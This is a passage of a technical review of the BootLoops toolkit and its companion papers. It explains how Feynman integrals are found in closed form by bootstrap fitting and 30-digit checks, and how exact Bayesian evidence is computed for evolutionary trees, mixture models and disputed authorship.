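| *The anisotropic Watson integral* (in preparation) | Mathematical physics | Proof that no formula of a given kind exists | Noam Elkies, Thomas Grimm |
| *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* | Economics | Rerunning published code | Isaiah Andrews, Jesse Shapiro |
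| *BootLoops* | Scientific computing | Description of the toolkit | None |
| Title unknown: tropical forests | Ecology | Exact test of neutral theory, then a model of tree lives | James O'Dwyer (collaborator) |
| Title unknown: pairs of mutations | Population genetics | Proven inequalities | Michael Desai (collaborator) |
| Title unknown: sunspots | Solar physics | Mortality statistics | Unknown |
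| Title unknown: stress rules | Linguistics | Database | Unknown |

These 24 entries account for at most 24 of the 36 papers, or 22 if Schwartz's total leaves out the toolkit paper and the unfinished one. At least 12 papers therefore remain unidentified. Some are probably about cosmology, since Sina lists it among the fields covered and none of the known titles is about it.

### Which papers had a specialist as coauthor

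Six of the 17 companion papers have coauthors, who are often impressive choices. Lewis, for example, helped develop stepping-stone sampling, a standard random-sampling method for comparing evolutionary trees, so he is well placed to judge an exact method that would replace it on small trees.

Schwartz is the only author of the other 11. This is unsurprising for most of the papers on physics and numerical software, because he specialises in particle physics and string theory is a neighbouring subject. But five of the 11 are about clinical trials, Medicare, ozone, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript. The other six companion papers outside physics and numerical software have a coauthor from the field or a closely related one. The account of Claude working alongside experts is accurate for the projects that Schwartz describes at length, but not for the whole collection.

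The risk differs among the five papers. The ozone and Medicare papers apply published rules to published data, so anyone can repeat the arithmetic, although a specialist would know better whether a discrepancy affects real decisions. The authorship paper uses mathematics related to that of the mixture paper, which Schwartz wrote with the statistician Subhabrata Sen, but a statistician would lack a Shakespeare scholar's knowledge. The Voynich paper seems to me the most at risk. Testing a theory on withheld pages can show that it fits badly, but judging how a medieval book was made also takes knowledge of scribes, inks and parchment.

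Some specialists may have helped without becoming authors. Of the 23 people thanked in the toolkit paper, 11 are coauthors or collaborators on projects in the table. The other 12 include the linguist Joe Pater, the political scientist Gary King and the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed. The acknowledgments don't link names to papers, so it is unclear from them whether anyone who studies hospitals or medieval manuscripts read the relevant draft.

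The full set of papers may include a larger share of joint work than the 17 companion papers do. Schwartz reports 19 coauthors, and the known projects account for 11 of them if O'Dwyer coauthored the forest paper. The other eight must have worked on the sunspot or linguistics papers, on the unidentified papers, or on the forest and mutation papers as additional coauthors.

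## Feynman integrals in closed form

BootLoops began with Feynman integrals, and they are still the best place to see its methods at work and to test them.

### What a Feynman integral is

When particles collide, they can exchange other particles, which can split and recombine before the final outcome. A Feynman diagram shows one way this can happen, with a line for each particle. If the lines form a closed loop, conservation of momentum does not determine how much momentum flows around it, so physicists integrate over every possible value. Each additional loop usually makes the diagram's contribution to the prediction smaller and the integral harder. Prisco, in *On the numerical evaluation of Feynman integrals through differential equations*, explains that physicists need the harder integrals because predictions have to become as accurate as the increasingly precise collider measurements.

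For a diagram with $L$ loops and $N$ internal lines, the integral is, apart from constant factors,

$$I(a_1,\dots,a_N)=\int \frac{d^dk_1\cdots d^dk_L}{D_1^{a_1}\cdots D_N^{a_N}},\qquad D_j=q_j^2-m_j^2.$$

The $k$'s are the loop momenta. Each internal line contributes a factor $D_j$ raised to a whole-number power $a_j$, where $D_j$ depends on the particle's momentum $q_j$ and mass $m_j$. The dimension $d=4-2\varepsilon$ is slightly shifted from four, which turns infinities into terms such as $1/\varepsilon$ that cancel in the final prediction.

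In the polynomial form from the previous section, each polynomial $P_i(x)$ is therefore raised to the power $\nu_i+b_i\varepsilon$. The masses and external momenta appear in their coefficients.

The "bubble" is a simple example. A particle splits into two particles of mass $m$, which then recombine. In two dimensions there are no infinities, and the integral is proportional to

$$J(z)=\int_0^1\frac{dx}{1+z\,x(1-x)},\qquad z=-\frac{p^2}{m^2},$$

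where $p$ is the momentum that passes through the diagram. The polynomial here is $1+z\,x(1-x)$, and its power is −1. A student could find a formula for $J$ by hand, but it is also small enough to show every step that BootLoops takes with harder integrals.

### Integration by parts

Physicists usually need many integrals from the same family, with the same diagram but different powers $a_j$, and computing each one separately would take far too long. Integration by parts relates these integrals to each other. Magerya (2023) explains in *IBP reduction with modular arithmetic and Rational Tracer* that shifting a loop momentum by any fixed vector leaves the integral unchanged, because the integration already covers every momentum. Certain derivatives therefore integrate to zero, and writing them out gives linear equations between integrals with different powers.

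The smallest case is a single line that closes on itself:

$$T(a)=\int\frac{d^dk}{(k^2-m^2)^a}.$$

The derivative of $k/(k^2-m^2)^a$ with respect to $k$ integrates to zero. Working it out gives

$$(d-2a)\,T(a)=2a\,m^2\,T(a+1).$$

Anyone who knows $T(1)$, the master integral of this family, can now find $T(2)$, $T(3)$ and so on without another integration. Larger families have several master integrals, and a program has to solve many such equations together to reduce the other integrals to them. Wilhelm (2025), in *ML for analytic calculations in theoretical physics*, describes a typical reduction from about 100,000 integrals to about 100.

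The same equations show how an integral changes with the masses and momenta. Differentiating $T(1)$ with respect to $m^2$ gives $T(2)$, which is a multiple of $T(1)$ by the relation above. The master integrals of any family likewise satisfy a closed system of differential equations.

### Limiting the possible answers

In the 1950s and 1960s, some physicists tried to work out the probabilities of collisions from general principles, without a detailed theory of the forces. Geoffrey Chew called this the bootstrap. Schwartz uses a more modest version that determines one integral at a time. It combines two methods he had helped develop. The Landau bootstrap starts from the points where an integral can be singular, and analytic regression fits a formula to very accurate values of the integral.

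The bootstrap's five stages are, in order, the singularities, a general formula based on the geometry, exact constraints, accurate values and the remaining coefficients.

The bubble's possible singularities are $z=-4$, $z=0$ and infinity. At $z=-4$, where $p^2=4m^2$, the energy is just enough to create two real particles of mass $m$. The bubble is the simplest of the banana diagrams, in which several lines connect the same two points. *Banana D-modules* (2026) lists the singular points for any number of loops $L$ when all the masses are equal. Besides zero and infinity, they are $p^2=(L+1)^2m^2$, $(L-1)^2m^2$ and so on, so the two-loop diagram has them at $9m^2$ and $m^2$.

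To find the geometry, Claude looks at the "maximal cut", a simpler integral in which all the internal particles satisfy the energy-momentum relation of real particles. For the bubble, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{z(z+4)}$. Claude can often identify the geometry from a square root inside the cut integral. If the polynomial under the root is quadratic, integration gives logarithms and the geometry is a sphere. If it is cubic or quartic, integration usually gives elliptic integrals and the geometry is an elliptic curve.

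K3 surfaces and Calabi-Yau threefolds are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. String theorists know Calabi-Yau shapes well, because the theory's extra dimensions might be curled up in one. According to *Banana D-modules*, an equal-mass banana diagram with $L$ loops has a Calabi-Yau geometry of dimension $L-1$: an elliptic curve at two loops, a K3 surface at three and a threefold at four. The cut also satisfies a differential equation of order $L$, and the toolkit can identify the geometry from such an equation. *Feynman integrals beyond Polylogarithms* (2025) notes that these integrals appear in precise predictions for colliders and in calculations of gravitational waves.

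Claude can now write down the general formula. With $r=\sqrt{z(z+4)}$, the candidates for the bubble are

$$J(z)=\frac1r\left[c_1\ln z+c_2\ln(z+4)+c_3\ln\frac{2+z+r}{2}+c_4\right].$$

Physicists call the expressions inside the logarithms "letters". More complicated integrals need products of logarithms, as well as functions such as the dilogarithm, which comes from integrating a logarithm. Each function has a weight, which is one for a logarithm and two for a dilogarithm. Every term in the formula must have the right total weight, which keeps the list of possible terms finite.

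An exact constraint removes most of the unknowns. The original integral contains no square root, so replacing $r$ by $-r$ must leave $J$ unchanged. The factor $1/r$ changes sign, so the bracket must change sign too. The third logarithm does this, because

$$\frac{2+z+r}{2}\cdot\frac{2+z-r}{2}=1.$$

The other three terms keep their sign, so $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_4$ must all be zero.

For larger integrals, Claude also uses the symmetries of the diagram, rules about which singularity can appear first, and the requirement that all the pieces fit together as derivatives of one function. Physicists are still finding new constraints. *New Tools in the Landau Bootstrap* (Bargieła, Crisanti and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, based on how an integral jumps when its variables pass around a singular point. Some jumps cannot happen twice, and others always give the same result, whichever jumps came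 before. Each such constraint makes the final fit easier by leaving fewer unknowns.

### Recognizing a number from its digits

Only $c_3$ is left. At $z=1/2$, the root $r$ is 3/2 and the letter is 2. Numerical integration gives

$$J(1/2)=0.92419624074659374589\ldots$$

An integer-relation algorithm looks for whole numbers, not all zero, that combine given decimals to make zero. Suppose we give it this value together with $\ln 2$, $\ln 3$ and 1. It finds

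$$3J(1/2)-4\ln2=0.$$

So $J(1/2)=\frac43\ln2$, which makes $c_3=2$, and the formula is

$$J(z)=\frac2r\ln\frac{2+z+r}{2}.$$

We can test the formula at $z=4/3$, a point we didn't use. There the root is 8/3 and the letter is 3, so the formula predicts $\frac34\ln3=0.82395921650\ldots$ Direct integration gives the same digits.

The search can also find coincidental relations. With four numbers and coefficients up to size $H$, there are roughly $16H^4$ combinations, whose values all lie within a few multiples of $H$ of zero. The closest one typically misses zero by about $1/H^3$. If we knew the numbers to only six digits, coefficients of around 100 could produce a false match. With thirty digits, a false match would need coefficients about ten digits long, so coefficients as small as 3 and −4 are very convincing.

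Schwartz's rules for accepting a relation follow the same reasoning. The coefficients must be far smaller than those the available digits could match by chance. The relation must stay the same at two levels of precision, and the program must also find a relation deliberately planted as a control.

This estimate also shows why the constraints matter so much, since hundreds of unknowns can remain even after they are applied. To find 300 coefficients of up to three digits each from a single value, the program would need about 900 digits of that value. With values at several points, it needs fewer digits of each, because the coefficients are the same at every point.

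Some of the constants that Claude found are simple, such as $7\zeta(3)$ for the three-loop banana, where $\zeta(3)=1+\frac1{2^3}+\frac1{3^3}+\cdots$. Others may have no simple name. Mathematicians don't expect to be able to write the constants from a typical elliptic curve, for example, in terms of familiar ones. If the search finds nothing below a stated size, Schwartz leaves the constant in the formula as an explicit integral.

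### When a fit cannot work

For some integrals, more digits would not help. An elliptic curve has two independent "periods", one for each way around a doughnut, and the maximal cut gives only one of them. Some master integrals combine both. A formula that used only the first period would then need coefficients that change with the momenta, so no fixed coefficients can match the integral everywhere. Claude checks for this before computing any values, and works on such integrals through their differential equations instead.

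The second route also works for the bubble, whose equation is

$$z(z+4)\,J'(z)+(z+2)\,J(z)=2.$$

The 2 on the right comes from $T(1)$, the master integral of the simpler diagram that remains when one line of the bubble shrinks to a point. At $z=0$ the integrand is 1 everywhere, so $J(0)=1$. Solving the equation from this starting value gives the same formula as before.

A large family has a system of such equations. Where possible, the programs choose the master integrals so that $\varepsilon$ appears only as an overall factor. They can then find the terms of the answer in order, because each term is an integral of earlier ones. This method doesn't require guessing the coefficients, but it needs an exact starting value, and a large system can be hard to derive and solve.

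### The thirty-digit test

Whichever route produced the formula $F$, Schwartz compares it with a separately computed numerical value $I^{\text{num}}$ and requires

$$\frac{|F(s_k)-I^{\text{num}}(s_k)|}{|I^{\text{num}}(s_k)|}<10^{-30}$$

at every test point $s_k$. No test point may have played a part in deriving the formula, and the comparison has to succeed at two levels of precision. The formula must also be explicit, and a program must be able to evaluate it at any point without going back to the numerical method that supplied the check. Otherwise a large table of values could pass for a closed form.

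Schwartz puts the chance of accidental agreement at about one in $10^{30}$. This would be right if the wrong answers were random numbers, but mathematics contains some remarkable near misses. The integral

$$\int_0^\infty\cos(2x)\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\cos\frac{x}{n}\,dx$$

agrees with $\pi/8$ to more than forty decimal places, yet the two are different. A wrong formula for a Feynman integral would need a near miss of this kind at every test point, which is very hard to believe. The agreement is still numerical evidence and not a symbolic proof, as Schwartz himself points out.

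A shared mistake is a more realistic worry than a coincidence, because the same artificial-mass method often supplies both the values for the fit and those for the test. Schwartz uses a separate reduction for the test, which protects against errors in the reduction but not necessarily against a bug in the numerical solver. The two older evaluators with separate code, pySecDec and FIESTA, usually give far fewer than thirty digits, but a few digits are enough to expose most bugs.

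Physicists already accept results of this kind. In 2017, Stefano Laporta computed a four-loop correction to the electron's magnetic moment to 1,100 digits and used an integer-relation search to fit an analytic expression to it. Schwartz cites this calculation as part of the tradition he follows.

### Thirty integrals

Schwartz reports closed forms for 30 integrals with one to four loops. Earlier papers contain 15 of these formulas, and all 15 agree with his. He found no earlier computation of the other 15. The bootstrap produced 24 of the formulas, and the differential equations produced the other six.

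| Geometry | Integrals | Examples | Digits of agreement with a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 8 | Two-loop box diagrams, a three-loop ladder | 66 to 112 |
| Elliptic curve | 17 | Production of a Higgs boson from two gluons, production of two W bosons | 37 to 308 |
| K3 surface | 2 | Three-loop bananas | 47 and 110 |
| Calabi-Yau threefold | 2 | Four-loop bananas | 45 and 116 |
| Sphere, with a K3 surface in a simpler part of the diagram | 1 | A three-loop diagram for the scattering of light by light | 33 to 72 |

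Three companion papers give the details. *Polylogarithmic, elliptic, and Calabi-Yau Feynman integrals from a hybrid bootstrap* gives a derivation for each diagram. *Automated computation of Feynman integrals with BootLoops* also presents closed forms, and *Bootstrapping elliptic and Calabi-Yau Feynman integrals* adds checks in ball arithmetic. For two of the banana integrals, these checks confirm the constants in the formulas to more than 190 digits.

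The fifteen known integrals are the best evidence that the whole procedure works. Schwartz used the published formulas only for the final comparison, so an error in the setup, the numerical solver or the fit should have shown up as a mismatch. The original papers were probably in Claude's training data and could have influenced its choice of method, so the test was not entirely blind, but that influence would not make a wrong formula agree with a separate calculation to dozens of digits.

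It is harder to judge how much the fifteen new integrals will help physicists. They include a two-loop "kite" diagram with unequal masses and a contribution to light-by-light scattering, in which photons deflect one another. Some of the thirty formulas cover only particular cases, such as a diagram whose squared masses are in the ratio 1:2:3:5. The formula for producing two W bosons includes the exact mass of the top quark, which makes the integral much harder, but it holds only along a line of possible energies and angles. A full prediction needs the whole two-dimensional range and all the other integrals that contribute to the process. The new formulas are therefore mostly components for predictions, or difficult test cases for other programs.

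The integrals are numbered up to 35, but five numbers are missing, and the toolkit paper does not explain why. Even if all five were failures, 30 successes out of 35 would be a high rate for such difficult integrals. The number of loops alone is a poor measure of difficulty. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a nine-loop calculation by Claude in a theory far more symmetric than those that describe real collisions.

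### Seedling and the cost of a reduction

Claude usually has to reduce the integrals to master integrals before it can compute accurate values or solve the differential equations. In *Efficient AI-Inspired Reduction of Feynman Integrals via Tube Seeding*, Berman, Charton and colleagues (2026) describe this step as a frequent bottleneck in calculations for particle collisions and gravitational waves.

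The computing time and memory needed depend heavily on the choice of "seeds", the sets of powers that the program inserts into the general relations to get actual equations. For $T(a)$, the seeds 1, 2, 3 and 4 are enough to reduce $T(5)$ to $T(1)$. But a planar two-loop box diagram has seven internal lines, and its family needs two further factors that appear only in numerators. If the program allows up to two extra powers on the lines and up to four in the numerators, there are $36\times15=540$ seeds, and each gives ten equations. The smaller diagrams inside the box add many more. The program can't finish the reduction to master integrals if it has too few seeds, but with too many it uses time and memory on equations that it doesn't need.

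The number of equations gives only a rough idea of how much computation is needed to solve the system. The program solves it by using one equation to eliminate an integral from the others. This can add new terms to those equations, so short equations gradually become long. *SecRed* (2026), which describes another reduction program, reports that running time depends more on this growth and the order of the steps than on the number of equations, but that researchers don't yet understand the relationship well enough to use it to choose equations. For similar reasons, *Reinforcement Learning and Metaheuristics for Feynman Integral Reduction* (2025) measures computation by the number of arithmetic operations instead of the number of seeds.

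Schwartz's Seedling, which has its own companion paper, addresses this problem by adding the seeds in stages and predicting, before a reduction starts, how much memory it will need. The prediction is particularly useful to an agent, which could otherwise start a job that runs for days and then fails for lack of memory. If the reduction is predicted to need too much memory, Claude can change the plan or use a second new program, Winnow. Winnow extracts the differential equation for one part of a family that is too large to reduce as a whole, and supplies a separate proof for each relation it uses.

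The toolkit paper does not report how accurate Seedling's predictions are or how much time its stages save. Berman and colleagues instead used machine learning to discover a new rule for choosing seeds. Comparing the two programs on the same families would show whether Seedling's stages improve on a better fixed rule.

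## Exact Bayesian evidence for evolutionary trees, mixtures and authorship

The relations used to reduce Feynman integrals also hold for Bayesian evidence, which biologists and statisticians have mostly estimated by random sampling. Four of the companion papers compute it exactly, for evolutionary trees, mixed populations and texts with more than one author. The toolkit paper explains these calculations, and the companion papers report the findings on particular data sets.

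### Comparing hypotheses by their evidence

A hypothesis usually leaves something open. Someone who suspects that a coin is biased, for instance, may have no idea how strong the bias is. The Bayesian evidence $Z$ for a hypothesis is the probability of the data averaged over its unknown parameters $\theta$:

$$Z=\int P(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The weight $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior, which describes how plausible each value of $\theta$ was before anyone saw the data. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two hypotheses' evidences. Multiplying the odds between the hypotheses before seeing the data by this factor gives the odds afterwards.

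The earlier run of ten throws had eight heads. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1024. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the evidence for a biased coin is 1/495, so the Bayes factor is 1024/495, or about 2.1. Someone who started with even odds should now assign a probability of about 2/3 to the coin being biased. Schwartz cites a common convention under which a factor below about three is "not worth more than a bare mention".

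A bias of exactly 0.8 would make the result 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does, but nobody proposed 0.8 before the throws. The average also includes biases such as 0.1, which make eight heads almost impossible, and including them lowers the evidence for a vague hypothesis.

The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. Suppose we know that the coin, if biased, can only favour heads, so that its probability of heads lies between 1/2 and 1. The Bayes factor is then 1981/495, or about 4.0, which is above the threshold of three. Both factors are exact, but this change of prior nearly doubles the answer, while a sampling estimate from ten thousand draws would be off by about one percent. How much an exact method helps a field therefore depends on whether sampling error was a serious problem there.

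### Counts in place of powers

For counted data, as explained earlier, the evidence is an integral of polynomials $P_k$, the probabilities of the outcomes, each raised to its count $u_k$. A prior that is not uniform can add further factors, so that, apart from a constant,

$$Z=\int_{[0,1]^d}\prod_k P_k(x)^{u_k}\prod_e x_e^{\alpha_e-1}\,d^dx.$$

The exponents $\alpha_e$ describe the prior, and setting them all to 1 makes it uniform. The integral has the same parts as a Feynman integral written in polynomial form.

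| In a Feynman integral | In the evidence |
|---|---|
| Polynomials determined by the diagram | Probabilities of the outcomes |
| Powers of the internal lines | Number of times each outcome occurred |
| Relations between integrals whose powers differ by one | Relations between data sets that differ by one observation |
| Master integrals | A finite set of evidences that determine all the others |

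The coin shows where the relations come from. Write $Z(h,t)$ for the integral of $x^h(1-x)^t$, with $h$ heads and $t$ tails. The product $x^{h+1}(1-x)^{t+1}$ is zero at both ends of the range, so its derivative integrates to zero, which gives

$$(h+1)\,Z(h,t+1)=(t+1)\,Z(h+1,t).$$

This is integration by parts, just as in the Feynman case. Since $x$ and $1-x$ add up to 1, we also have $Z(h+1,t)+Z(h,t+1)=Z(h,t)$. Together the two equations give

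$$Z(h+1,t)=\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}\,Z(h,t),$$

which is the rule for one more head from the section on the toolkit. Statisticians have long known it as Laplace's rule of succession, and nobody needs particle physics to find it. The physicists' programs become useful when there are several unknowns and the equations are too complicated to solve by hand.

### Two species and one branch

Exact evidence is harder to compute for an evolutionary tree than for a coin because the probabilities come from a model of how DNA changes. The simplest such model, Jukes–Cantor, makes each of the four bases equally likely to change into any of the others. The length $t$ of a branch is the expected number of substitutions per site. With $x=e^{-4t/3}$, a base is the same at both ends of the branch with probability $(1+3x)/4$, and ends the branch as any particular one of the other three with probability $(1-x)/4$.

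If the branch has no length, $x$ is 1 and the base does not change. On an infinitely long branch, $x$ is 0 and all four bases are equally likely, whatever the starting base was.

Suppose two species have the same base at three sites and different bases at a fourth. The calculation needs a prior for the branch length, and Schwartz uses an exponential distribution with rate 4/3. Its density exactly cancels the factor that comes from changing variables from $t$ to $x$, so every value of $x$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Apart from a constant factor of 1/4 per site for the first species' base, the evidence is

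$$\int_0^1\left(\frac{1+3x}{4}\right)^3\frac{1-x}{4}\,dx=\frac1{256}\int_0^1\left(1+8x+18x^2-27x^4\right)dx=\frac{7}{320}.$$

If the species were unrelated, $x$ would be 0 and the same data would have probability 1/256. These four sites therefore give a Bayes factor of 5.6 in favor of a relationship.

This problem has a recurrence too. With $s$ matching and $d$ differing sites, one more match changes the evidence to

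$$Z(s+1,d)=\frac{(s+1)\,Z(s,d)+4^{-(s+d+1)}}{s+d+2}.$$

Starting from $Z(0,0)=1$, the rule gives $(1+\frac14)/2=\frac58$ for a single matching site. The term $4^{-(s+d+1)}$ is the probability of the enlarged data for two unrelated species. It appears because the integrand is not zero at $x=0$, and the coin's rule has no such term. The differential equation for the bubble diagram also had an extra term, which came from the simpler diagram left when one line shrinks to a point. Here the simpler problem is two species with no branch connecting them.

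### Four species and five branches

Four is the smallest number of species for which an unrooted tree (one that does not mark the common ancestor) can have more than one shape. A four-species tree has a branch for each species and a fifth in the middle that separates them into two pairs. Humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans can be paired in three ways, and biologists accept the one that puts humans with chimpanzees.

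At each site, the four species can show any of $4^4=256$ patterns of bases. The Jukes–Cantor model treats all bases alike, so only the agreements matter, and the patterns fall into 15 classes. To find a pattern's probability, a program adds up the possibilities for the unknown bases at the two inner junctions of the tree. The result is a polynomial $f_p$ in $x_1,\dots,x_5$, in which no variable has a power above one. If $N_p$ sites belong to class $p$, the evidence for a tree is

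$$Z=\int_{[0,1]^5}\prod_{p=1}^{15}f_p(x)^{N_p}\,d^5x.$$

A single site is still manageable by hand. Suppose humans and chimpanzees both have A there, while gorillas and orangutans both have G. On the accepted tree, the probability of this pattern is

$$f=\frac{(1+3x_1x_2)(1+3x_3x_4)-x_5\,(x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2)(x_3+x_4+2x_3x_4)}{256}.$$

Each variable averages 1/2, and they are independent, so the evidence is

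$$\frac{1}{256}\left[\left(\frac74\right)^2-\frac12\left(\frac32\right)^2\right]=\frac{31}{4096}.$$

The polynomials for the two rival trees each give 11/4096. One site of this kind therefore favours the accepted tree over either rival by 31 to 11, a factor of about 2.8.

For a longer alignment, the product expands into a sum of terms such as $c\,x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_5^{m_5}$, each of which integrates to $c$ divided by $(m_1+1)\cdots(m_5+1)$. All the coefficients are fractions, so the total is also a fraction. With a thousand sites, each power can be as high as 1,000, which allows about $10^{15}$ different terms, and the total's denominator can have thousands of digits.

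To avoid handling such long numbers, the program works with remainders after division by various primes, then combines them. For example, 17 is the only whole number from 0 to 34 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7. The length of the alignment limits the size of the denominator, so the program can determine when it has used enough primes. Schwartz requires two reconstructions from different sets of primes to agree, and compares the fraction with a separate numerical integration.

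Five species have 15 possible trees with seven branches each, and Schwartz reports exact fractions for these too. Ten species have 2,027,025 trees with 17 branches each. The software package JaCK & Jill handles four species and returns exact fractions under the Jukes–Cantor model and the Kimura model, which lets some substitutions be more frequent than others. In other cases it returns only proven limits, and if the ranges for two trees overlap, the comparison is inconclusive.

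### Estimating the evidence by sampling

Biologists usually want trees of dozens or hundreds of species, so they rely on sampling. For a long time many used the harmonic mean estimator, which *An alternative marginal likelihood estimator for phylogenetic models* (2010) describes as one of the most popular tools for estimating the evidence. This method takes parameter values drawn in proportion to how well they fit both the data and the prior, averages the reciprocal of the likelihood over them, and inverts the result. It is easy to program because the main analysis already produces the draws.

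The coin is enough to expose the trouble with it. The variance of the averaged quantity depends on

$$\int_0^1\frac{dx}{x^8(1-x)^2},$$

which is infinite. Draws with $x$ near zero would contribute enormous reciprocals, but they are so rare that a program may never make one. The estimate can then look stable and be badly wrong.

Stepping-stone sampling is much safer. It starts from the prior and brings in the likelihood gradually by raising it to a power that increases from 0 to 1. With the coin, using the power 1/2 as a single intermediate step gives

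$$\int_0^1x^4(1-x)\,dx=\frac1{30},\qquad\frac{1}{495}=\frac1{30}\times\frac{2}{33}.$$

The program estimates the two ratios, 1/30 and 2/33, separately. Each is easier to estimate than the overall ratio, because the distributions on either side of a step overlap more. Real analyses use many steps. MrBayes, a standard program for evolutionary trees, includes the method.

*Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) used MrBayes on data simulated under the Jukes–Cantor model to estimate how much probability the correct tree should receive on average, and its two methods disagreed. Counting how often the program visited the correct tree gave an average negative log probability of 9.4, while combining stepping-stone estimates gave 8.9. The two were supposed to agree within 0.1. Because these are natural logarithms, the gap of 0.5 corresponds to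 a factor of about 1.65. The paper attributes the gap to rough approximations in both calculations, and counting visits does tend to understate the probability.

JaCK & Jill could not have settled the disagreement, because the simulated trees were so large that exact fractions would have taken too much computation. Four species have only 15 possible trees even when the position of the common ancestor counts, so the average for them could not exceed $\ln15\approx2.7$.

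### What an exact fraction adds for trees

The exact result is probably most useful as a test. A developer can run a sampling program on four species and compare its answers with the exact fractions to see whether its error bars are accurate. Failing would be a good reason to distrust the program, but the test can't prove that it works for fifty species.

Exact fractions can also prove that two trees have equal evidence. For example, if swapping the names of two species turns one tree into the other and leaves all the pattern counts unchanged, the exact calculation gives both trees the same fraction. A sampling program gives two nearby numbers, and no amount of further sampling can prove them equal. Few real alignments have this symmetry, so this use too is mainly for testing software.

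Sampling error seems a smaller problem for quartets than the choice of prior. Schwartz's convenient prior has a mean branch length of 0.75 substitutions per site, which is very long for close relatives. Human and chimpanzee DNA differs at about 1.2 percent of comparable sites, so the branch from their common ancestor to humans is roughly 0.006 long. The prior gives a branch that short less than a one percent chance.

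The exact method also allows exponential priors with other means. With a mean of 0.1, the single site discussed above favours the accepted tree by a factor of 16 instead of 2.8. The rival trees need at least two substitutions at that site to produce the pattern, which is much less likely when branches are short. Both factors are exact, and they differ far more than two careful sampling estimates of the same factor would for four species.

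A single site is an extreme case, since a long alignment largely determines the branch lengths. But the effect does not always disappear. Ziheng Yang and Bruce Rannala found in 2005 that the prior on branch lengths influences the probability of the tree. In lecture slides on model selection, Lewis (2024) warns students that a prior can "potentially turn a good model bad", for example by excluding the parameter values that fit the data. He is a coauthor of both phylogenetics papers, so his team presumably knows the difficulty well.

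More data cannot correct a wrong model either, and can even make the conclusion worse. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40 percent or 60 percent of the time. They are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Getting 5,050 heads in ten thousand throws is quite ordinary, yet it produces a Bayes factor of $1.5^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$, in favor of 60 percent. Another ten thousand throws might support 40 percent almost as strongly.

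*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) finds a similar effect with evolutionary trees. One of its simulations uses a "star tree", in which all the lineages separate at the same moment, so none of the three trees with a middle branch deserves more support than the others. The paper counts how often one of them still receives an extreme probability, and concludes that Bayesian model selection can produce spurious confidence. An exact calculation would add digits to the probabilities but would not remove that confidence. In real DNA, different genes can also have different histories. In a sizeable part of the genome, gorillas are closer to humans or to chimpanzees than those two are to each other, so any single tree for the whole genome is an approximation.

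### One population or several

Sampling has caused more trouble for mixture models, which describe data from several unlabelled populations. For example, a doctor may want to know whether patients with the same symptoms have one disease or two.

A small case needs only two coins from a bag. Someone throws each coin twice and gets two heads from one and two tails from the other. Does the bag contain one kind of coin or two? With one kind of unknown bias $p$, the evidence is $\int_0^1p^2(1-p)^2\,dp=\frac1{30}$. With two kinds, a coin has bias $p$ with probability $w$ and bias $q$ otherwise, and the evidence is

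$$\int_{[0,1]^3}\left[wp^2+(1-w)q^2\right]\left[w(1-p)^2+(1-w)(1-q)^2\right]dw\,dp\,dq=\frac{8}{135}.$$

The Bayes factor for two kinds is 16/9, or about 1.8, which is weak support.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each way of assigning the two coins to the two kinds. A hundred coins would give $2^{100}$ terms, about $10^{30}$, which is why exact calculation looked hopeless. But coins with the same result are interchangeable, so a program only has to record how many coins with each result belong to the first kind. If 30 coins gave no heads, 40 gave one and 30 gave two, that leaves $31\times41\times31=39{,}401$ cases, which a computer can handle easily.

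The BootLoops program Mixalot evaluates such finite sums, using the method that Lin, Sturmfels and Xu published in 2009. Schwartz writes that people had treated these evidences as intractable for decades, which is a little strong, since others had already calculated them exactly for some discrete data. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) gives closed forms for such cases and recommends them as a benchmark for sampling methods, and *Exact Bayesian Analysis of Mixtures* (2010) also covers the subject. The companion paper by Schwartz and Subhabrata Sen has a subtitle that suggests a wider range, "from two components to infinity".

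Sampling is difficult here because the names of the populations are arbitrary. If the first and second kinds of coin swap names, each keeping its bias and share, the bag is unchanged. With four populations, each explanation of the data therefore has 24 equally good versions, and a sampler that stays near one of them can make some estimators wrong by a factor of 24. In *Evidence estimation in finite and infinite mixture models and applications*, Hairault, Robert and Rousseau (2022) call the evidence of a mixture notoriously difficult to estimate. They compare several sampling methods and note that testing for the number of populations still lacks a fully satisfactory solution.

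So an exact method removes an obstacle for mixtures, at least when the data are discrete. It doesn't help in the same way with continuous measurements such as height, because hardly any two people have exactly the same height, so there are almost no identical values to group. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior, and rises from 16/9 to 8/3 if the two coins are more likely to have extreme biases, with a prior density proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

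Hairault and colleagues also point out that comparing models by Bayes factor is known to give the right number of populations as the amount of data grows. That guarantee assumes that the data come from a mixture of the specified kind. If a single population differs slightly in shape from the one in the model, adding a second population that doesn't exist can improve the fit.

### Who wrote how much

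The authorship paper treats a text as a mixture of its authors. Researchers have mostly used counts of function words, such as articles and prepositions, to assign a disputed text to one person. These words are useful because writers choose them without much thought and need them whatever the subject. Schwartz instead compares ways of dividing a text among several authors, treating each as a separate hypothesis and calculating its evidence with an explicit formula.

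The best-known test case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the United States Constitution. According to *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), Hamilton claimed 63 of the essays in a note he left before his death in 1804, but other lists differed. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays, with very strong odds for most of them.

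The word "upon" shows how a mixture differs from a choice between two authors. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in five thousand. Suppose it occurs twice in an essay of 2,000 words, where Hamilton alone would average six and Madison alone 0.4. If Hamilton wrote an unknown share $w$ of the words, the chance that any given word is "upon" is $r=0.0002+0.0028\,w$, and the evidence for shared authorship is proportional to

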